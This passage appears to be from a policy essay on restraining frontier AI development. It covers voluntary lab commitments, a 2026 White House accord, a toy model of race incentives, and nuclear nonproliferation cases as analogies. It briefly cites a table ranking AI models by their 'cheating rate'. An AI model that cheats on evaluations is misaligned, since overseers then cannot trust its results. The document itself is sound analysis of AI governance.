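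Most of what the companies announced was probably in their own interest anyway, since they depend on encryption themselves and would not want rivals or criminals to obtain the findings. The government more likely affected the timing and what they kept secret, since they consulted it closely on both. The companies also influenced the government. VandeHei reports that their warnings led the agency to tell the public to upgrade its encryption sooner than even they had expected.

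### The case for voluntary openness

The companies can argue that they already do much more than the law demands. Neither California nor New York requires a company to let outside evaluators in, and no law required Anthropic to give METR staff a desk or OpenAI to publish how much of its research its agents can do. A company can also change a voluntary arrangement within weeks, as Anthropic did with METR's terms between the two autumn reviews, while legislators may take years to amend a law.

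A legal requirement might even reduce what outsiders learn. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, kept looking and disclosed a fourth. A company that faced a large fine for each incident might look for legal grounds not to search 481 million records. Some safety regulators deal with this problem by protecting those who report accidents promptly, so the risk is as much a reason to write the law carefully as to have no law.

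In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) extended the voluntary approach by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection that each company is supposed to have: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

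In December each company agreed to hire its auditor by the end of 2026, set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If the companies keep to this, outside review will spread from the most willing developer to several that have so far shown reviewers much less. That would be a gain, since the model with the second-worst cheating rate in Gray Swan's table comes from a signer that was late with its Seoul framework. But each company will choose its own auditor and decide what to show it. An auditor that finds a dangerous model will report to the company's directors, who also answer to shareholders if the company falls behind.

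## Whether restraint needs a credible threat

Company leaders told Tegmark that they could not slow down alone. Outsiders cannot tell whether these leaders would have stopped if they had been sure that their rivals would stop too. Outsiders can still work out which beliefs would lead a developer to stop, and compare their conclusions with what happened when states pressed other states to give up nuclear weapons.

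### How a developer might decide

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let B be what a developer gains by going ahead with a dangerous system, q the chance that this system causes a disaster, and L what the developer would lose in a disaster. Let r be the chance that somebody else causes a disaster anyway. The developer's own system makes matters worse only when nobody else would have caused a disaster, so going ahead adds an expected loss of qL(1 − r). Let p be the chance that someone catches and punishes the developer, and C the size of the penalty. The developer goes ahead if

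B > qL(1 − r) + pC

Suppose that B is 10, L is 200 and the developer puts q at 10%.

| Chance that others cause a disaster (r) | What else changes | Expected cost of going ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 20 | Stops |
| 80% | Nothing | 4 | Goes ahead |
| 80% | A 30% chance of a penalty of 21 | 10.3 | Stops |
| 80% | The developer comes to think q is 26% | 10.4 | Stops |
| 40% | Nothing | 12 | Stops |

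A developer with no dangerous rivals stops on its own. If it thinks others will probably cause a disaster whatever it does, it has little reason to hold back, and the expected penalty, pC, must exceed 6 to stop it. If the chance of punishment, p, is 30%, the penalty, C, must exceed 20. But if somebody can assure the developer that the chance of others causing a disaster, r, is only 40%, it stops without any penalty.

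Persuasion changes q, the developer's own estimate of the danger, while assurance changes r and threats change pC. Persuasion and assurance can work together even when neither is enough alone. If argument raises q to 15% while r stays at 80%, the expected cost is only 6. If assurance lowers r to 60% while q stays at 10%, the cost is 8. With both changes, the cost rises to 12 and the developer stops. An envoy with no power to punish might therefore succeed with help from someone who can show the developer what its rivals are doing.

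The model leaves out a belief that makes developers much harder to stop. A developer that considers itself unusually careful may believe that winning would let it prevent disasters caused by others. Suppose it thinks its victory would cut r from 80% to 50%. It then expects an 80% chance of disaster if it holds back and a 55% chance if it goes ahead. The 55% combines a 10% chance from its own system with a 50% chance from others in the remaining 90% of cases. Because a disaster is a loss of 200, going ahead seems to reduce its expected loss by 50. It also expects the gain of 10, so the expected penalty must exceed 60 to stop it. With a 30% chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 200, the whole loss from a disaster. Companies that say they must stay at the front to make AI safe reason roughly this way. Assurance that rivals have stopped would undercut this argument better than a threat,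 because it would remove the danger the company claims to be protecting people from.

The gain and the danger may also rise together. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that its makers would then also be most likely to lose control of it. A state that expects a very large B should therefore also expect a large q, but its choice still depends on r. If B doubles to 20 and q to 20%, the state still stops when r is zero and goes ahead when r is 80%. The paper calls such a situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer joint restraint and race only if they expect others to race.

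### How careful the racers would be

Unlike this model, in which a developer can stop, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that no team drops out and examines how much care each would take. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

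A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 would not care who won. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, in a race where ability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
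|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two because a team that cuts corners runs the extra risk only if it wins. In a larger field it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. But when teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner of a large field is likely to be skilled enough to win without taking risks.

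Knowing who is ahead raises the danger in every column, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. But the model includes no agreement to stop, so teams can learn only who is ahead. Learning that a rival had shut down its project would be different, because there would be one fewer team in the race.

A race can also weaken a developer's reasons to stop. Suppose that in the earlier example q starts at 10% and r at 60%, so the expected cost of going ahead is 8. All the developers then take less care over safety, which raises q to 20% and r to 85%. The developer's system is now twice as dangerous, but its expected cost of going ahead falls to 6 because it thinks disaster is now more likely even if it stops.

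Armstrong and colleagues suggest two approaches that don't require a threat: reducing enmity by sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by merging them. OpenAI made a similar commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first and to start helping it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so a rival can hardly rely on the promise.

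### Why states keep their promises

Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether states need threats to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom cheat on purpose, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, from governments lacking the money or staff to do what they promised, and from the time that large changes take. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only about half had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help, which a threat would not have given them.

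Chayes and Chayes also think that governments comply partly out of habit. Once a state has signed a treaty, its officials follow the rule without recalculating the costs and benefits each time, and an official who wants to break it has to win an argument first. They admit that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties in general, and they treat a tendency to comply as a useful assumption.

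Their example of oil tankers is particularly relevant to AI. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody could see what captains did there, and stricter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 the rules changed to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships discharge. Shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, and nearly every owner complied. Limits on chips are likewise easier to check than limits on how developers use them, because inspectors can count chips.

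Some of their other examples fit less well. After years of failed appeals, Japan agreed to a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after American hints of sanctions and a suggestion that it would otherwise lose the chance to host a conference. Japan understood both rules and had the means to follow them, so it did not need help to comply.

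Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses much less than before but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. Someone who only counted mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals were useless. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. By that measure, many famous arms treaties were shallow. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, reduced missile launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

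A deeper treaty gives states more reason to cheat, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Deeper treaties therefore need harsher punishments. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to a 5% cut, each need only threaten to suspend the agreement for two periods to deter the other from cheating. Larger cuts require threats of longer suspensions, and in their example even a threat to end the agreement permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

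Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in real trade agreements. Under the old world trade rules, governments had used the formal right to retaliate only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic. Downs and colleagues also cite deliberate cheating, which clearer wording or technical advice would not have fixed. For example, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was a fifth heavier than Japan announced under the naval treaty of the 1920s.

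A halt to AI development would be among the deepest agreements states had ever made, which seems to strongly support the case for enforcement. But Downs and colleagues concede that their argument loses its force if states seldom face a prisoners' dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Whether AI is such a case depends, in the model, on q. When r is zero, a developer that puts q above 5% stops without a penalty, because 200 × 5% is 10. A developer that puts q below 5% goes ahead even if every rival has stopped. An envoy who raised a developer's estimate from 3% to 10% would therefore remove the need for a threat. The developer would still race against dangerous rivals, but it would stop if it were assured that they had stopped too.

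States seem to respond to how others behave. Kaplow (2014) argued that when each treaty member's restraint depends on the others' restraint, the treaty's track record should affect later compliance, and found strong support in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules. If the same holds for AI, a few early violations that go unanswered could undo an agreement even among members that would have preferred to keep it.

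### Threats against countries that depend on the United States

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme, so those with most to lose never begin. On this account, sanctions are imposed only on the states that care least about them. Miller therefore considers the poor reputation of sanctions misleading, because it is based on the most visible targets, such as North Korea, which carried on.

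Counting only the sanctions that are imposed makes threats look weaker than they are, because sanctions fall on the hardest cases. Suppose twenty states consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters fifteen of them, and one of the remaining five gives up after sanctions begin. Imposed sanctions worked in only one case out of five, but threatened and imposed sanctions together stopped sixteen of the twenty states. Downs and colleagues describe a similar error in the opposite direction, in which promises look stronger than they are because states choose treaties they can easily keep.

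Nicholas Miller of Brown University used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and found support for the idea that restraint needs a credible threat. By his count, nearly a dozen states started nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The drop fits the timing of a change in US policy, which from 1976 made military and economic support conditional on giving up nuclear weapons. Other things also changed, including the spread of the non-proliferation treaty after 1970 and the later improvement in relations between the superpowers.

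Taiwan is one of the main cases in Miller (2014), *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*. It began secret work on nuclear weapons after China tested a bomb in 1964, and it depended on the United States for trade, reactor fuel and protection. In the 1970s American pressure made it give up its plans to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but it later resumed some of the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, which then forced Taiwan to close the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Miller concludes that sanctions can stop a programme that is already running if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. In Taiwan's case, the United States had to apply pressure twice and needed an informant to know when to act.

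A threat also fails if the threatening state needs the target's help with something more urgent. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and resumed the aid, and Pakistan went on to test nuclear weapons in 1998.

West Germany had the strongest American protection of any ally, including nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of troops on its soil, and still wanted its own bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied its efforts to get one from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that protection alone may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants its own weapons as insurance. The protector may have to threaten to leave if the ally builds them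 and promise to stay if it does not.

Miller (2016), reviewing this work in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing and notes that twelve of America's twenty-seven Cold War allies explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite its protection. He also points out how much the promise mattered. When President Johnson dropped a plan to give West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear force, the Germans became interested in nuclear weapons again, although the United States was no less able to punish them than before.

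Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, doubts both explanations. If fear of losing American protection makes an ally want the bomb, threatening to withdraw that protection could make it want the bomb more. He also thinks the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea was too quiet to have taught other states much, and both countries later resumed suspicious work. In his view, a protector's best leverage is its ally's economic and technological dependence, and it is easier to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it. Miller similarly finds that sanctions work mainly before a programme begins.

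### When leaders had their own reasons

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons by itself and then given them all up. It made six bombs, mostly during the 1980s. At the time, other countries were refusing to sell it arms because of apartheid, and increasingly refusing to trade with it at all. F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the bombs soon after he became president in 1989. South Africa joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

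By 1989 South Africa had less use for the weapons. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some observers suspect that it also did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. Sanctions probably made ending the isolation more attractive, but South Africa had built all six bombs while under them. In the model's terms, the penalty may have mattered mainly because the benefit, B, had become so small.

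Two political scientists have tried to explain such choices by factors inside the country. Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who rely on foreign trade and investment for their political survival avoid nuclear weapons, which would frighten away investors, while leaders who benefit from closed economies are more willing to seek them. Jacques Hymans studied how leaders see their nation in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) and concluded that few of them truly want the bomb, and that those who do combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their country's powers.

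If Solingen is right, many governments would have held back without a threat. But a country that depends on foreign trade is also more vulnerable to American sanctions, so Solingen and Miller would expect almost the same countries to hold back. That makes it hard to tell from the list of countries which of them is right. Either way, a developer that needs outsiders' money and goodwill has more reasons to hold back than one that can fund itself.

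Argentina and Brazil come closest to restraint through assurance. Both had secret enrichment plants and suspected each other. After elected presidents replaced the generals in the 1980s, the two leaders invited each other to visit the plants, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency to inspect all of their plants. Neither had threatened to attack the other. The United States had tried for years to stop both programmes by restricting nuclear supplies, with little success. The visits worked partly because the new governments no longer wanted to compete, so it is uncertain how much visits would have achieved between determined rivals.

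North Korea is the clearest failure. In the spring of 1993, an article by Chayes and Chayes cited North Korea's agreement to admit inspectors as an example of successful pressure. That March, after the inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium, North Korea announced that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006.

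The confusion and incapacity that Chayes and Chayes describe cannot explain this, because North Korea knew what it had promised and was able to keep the promise. It also faced threats. The most serious, an attack, was hard to believe because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Economic threats had limited force against a government that traded little and let its people go hungry, especially as China did not want it to collapse.

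### The attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France but not yet started up. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by the standard Israel set, because the reactor never made plutonium for a bomb, but possibly a failure if the aim was to make Israel safer in the long run.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

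So the raid both slowed and sped up Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon, and whether it did more good than harm depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Saddam Hussein might eventually have used it to make a weapon. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had noticed him trying. On that view, Israel replaced a fairly visible danger with one that inspectors did not uncover until after the 1991 Gulf War.

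The attack probably gave Saddam a stronger reason to want a bomb, which raised B, and led Iraq to hide its work better, which lowered p. In the earlier example, stopping a developer that faced a 30% chance of punishment took a penalty of more than 20. If the developer hides its work well enough to cut that chance to 10%, the penalty must exceed 60. A threat can therefore become less effective if the target responds by hiding its work rather than giving it up.

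The result was different in Syria, which is not known to have built another reactor after Israel destroyed one in 2007. Syria had relied heavily on North Korean help, while Iraq had many scientists and plenty of oil money. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited attacks may halt a programme for a time, but that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by working harder, while the attacker feels safer than it should. AI developers are more like Iraq, because their knowledge is in many people's heads and they can copy their models to other computers.

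### Why a threat needs a promise

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained in the 1960s that a threat meant to stop someone includes a promise not to carry it out if they comply. To include this in the model, let s be the chance that the developer is penalized even if it stops. Only the difference between p and s then gives it a reason to stop, so the term pC becomes (p − s)C.

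In the example with r at 80%, that term must exceed 6. If p is 30%, the penalty must be above 20 when s is zero, above 30 when s is 10%, and above 120 when s is 25%. If s is also 30%, no penalty is large enough, and the threatening state would do better to make its promise easier to believe.

For some years Libya was the best example of such promises working. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Sanctions had hurt Libya for years, and Western agencies had just intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it. The invasion of Iraq that spring may have frightened him too, although Libya had sought a settlement since before that war. The negotiators persuaded him that they wanted to change his policy, not remove him. In return he got visits from Western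 leaders and an end to most sanctions.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked a popular uprising, and NATO aircraft bombed them under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that the disarmament deal was a trick to make Libya easier to invade. NATO governments could fairly answer that they intervened because he was attacking his own people. His programme had also been a long way from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have saved him. But a ruler considering a similar offer will notice that the promise covered only one of the reasons foreign powers might attack.

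Iran has had further reason for doubt. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of American non-proliferation policy cites this as an example of how tempting it is for a president to abandon promises made by a president of the other party. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

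In June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a new agreement, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. United Nations sanctions returned that September. In the first days of the fighting, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that using force to preserve Israel's nuclear monopoly could drive its rivals to seek weapons of their own.

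The attacks destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges and certainly slowed the work that inspectors knew about. Their effect on what Iran's leaders want will take longer to judge, as it did in Iraq. Iran faced penalties both when it kept to an agreement and when it did not, which is the case where s comes close to p. Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years before 2015, and that any promise to spare it would have depended on Iran's equally doubtful promise to comply.

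### What carries over to AI companies

Nuclear weapons differ from self-improving AI in that a government building a bomb runs little risk of destroying itself by accident. Its q is therefore close to zero, and only a smaller benefit or a larger penalty could stop it. The nuclear cases may therefore make threats look more necessary than they would be for a developer that believes its own system could kill it. For the same reason, they provide very little evidence about whether an envoy could persuade a developer of that danger.

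The advice to act early does apply to AI. Miller and Lanoszka disagree on much, but both find that it is easier to stop a state from starting a nuclear weapons program than to make it give one up. AI companies have already spent billions of dollars, so it is late to discourage them from building advanced AI at all. But none of them has yet handed its research over entirely to machines, so a rule against doing that, with a penalty announced in advance, could still be in place before they commit to it.

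Dependence matters for AI companies as it did for Taiwan, because they need chips, electricity, cloud computing and continual outside investment. Investors could make their money conditional on restraint, but most invested for the gains, so at present they probably raise B more than they raise the cost. An investor with shares in several rival developers has less reason to care which one wins, which amounts to lower enmity in the racing model. However, Google has long owned part of Anthropic, and the two companies still compete.

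Employees have shown that they can make a credible threat. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. The board had to believe them because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It could also trust them to drop the threat if it reinstated him, because they plainly preferred to stay. Altman was back within five days. But many of the employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, and they might be less united if they were asking the company to give up its main project.

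A smaller protest at Google did change what the company worked on. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to a contract to analyse military drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025, when its competitors were already taking such work.

One participant in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* proposed that programmers refuse to work on unsafe AGI, since they were in such demand that they could easily find other jobs. The proposal included a confidential hotline, because an employee may see too little of a project to judge its safety, and an anonymous website where people could record that they were willing to strike. The website would give employees the kind of assurance that companies lack, since each could see how many others would join before taking the risk. A strike would work less well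 once AI agents could do the strikers' jobs.

Legal liability, unlike threats between states, is limited by what a company owns. If the expected penalty must exceed 6 to deter a company worth 15, even a fine that took everything would need a better than 40% chance of being imposed. And if a system destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to sue. To restrain a developer that might cause such a disaster, the law would have to penalise taking the risk, or earlier, smaller accidents.

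Customers can punish faults they can see, such as cheating, but not the way a company uses AI in its own research. They also reward the company with the most capable model, so their spending can discourage restraint as well as encourage it.

The main difference between companies and states is that companies have a government above them. A court can enforce a penalty against OpenAI without risking a nuclear war. Courts can also hold officials to their promises, so companies could more easily trust a law protecting those that paused and reported a danger than Gaddafi could trust the assurances he received. The same law would bind all of a country's developers, so it would threaten each with penalties and also assure it that its domestic competitors faced the same rules.

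It is less certain that governments would impose the penalty. A government that sees its leading AI company as a military asset may excuse the company, as the United States excused Pakistan. A national law also cannot assure a company that developers abroad will hold back. If foreign developers keep r high, a company may still have reason to break the law or lobby against it, and its government may come to agree with the company.
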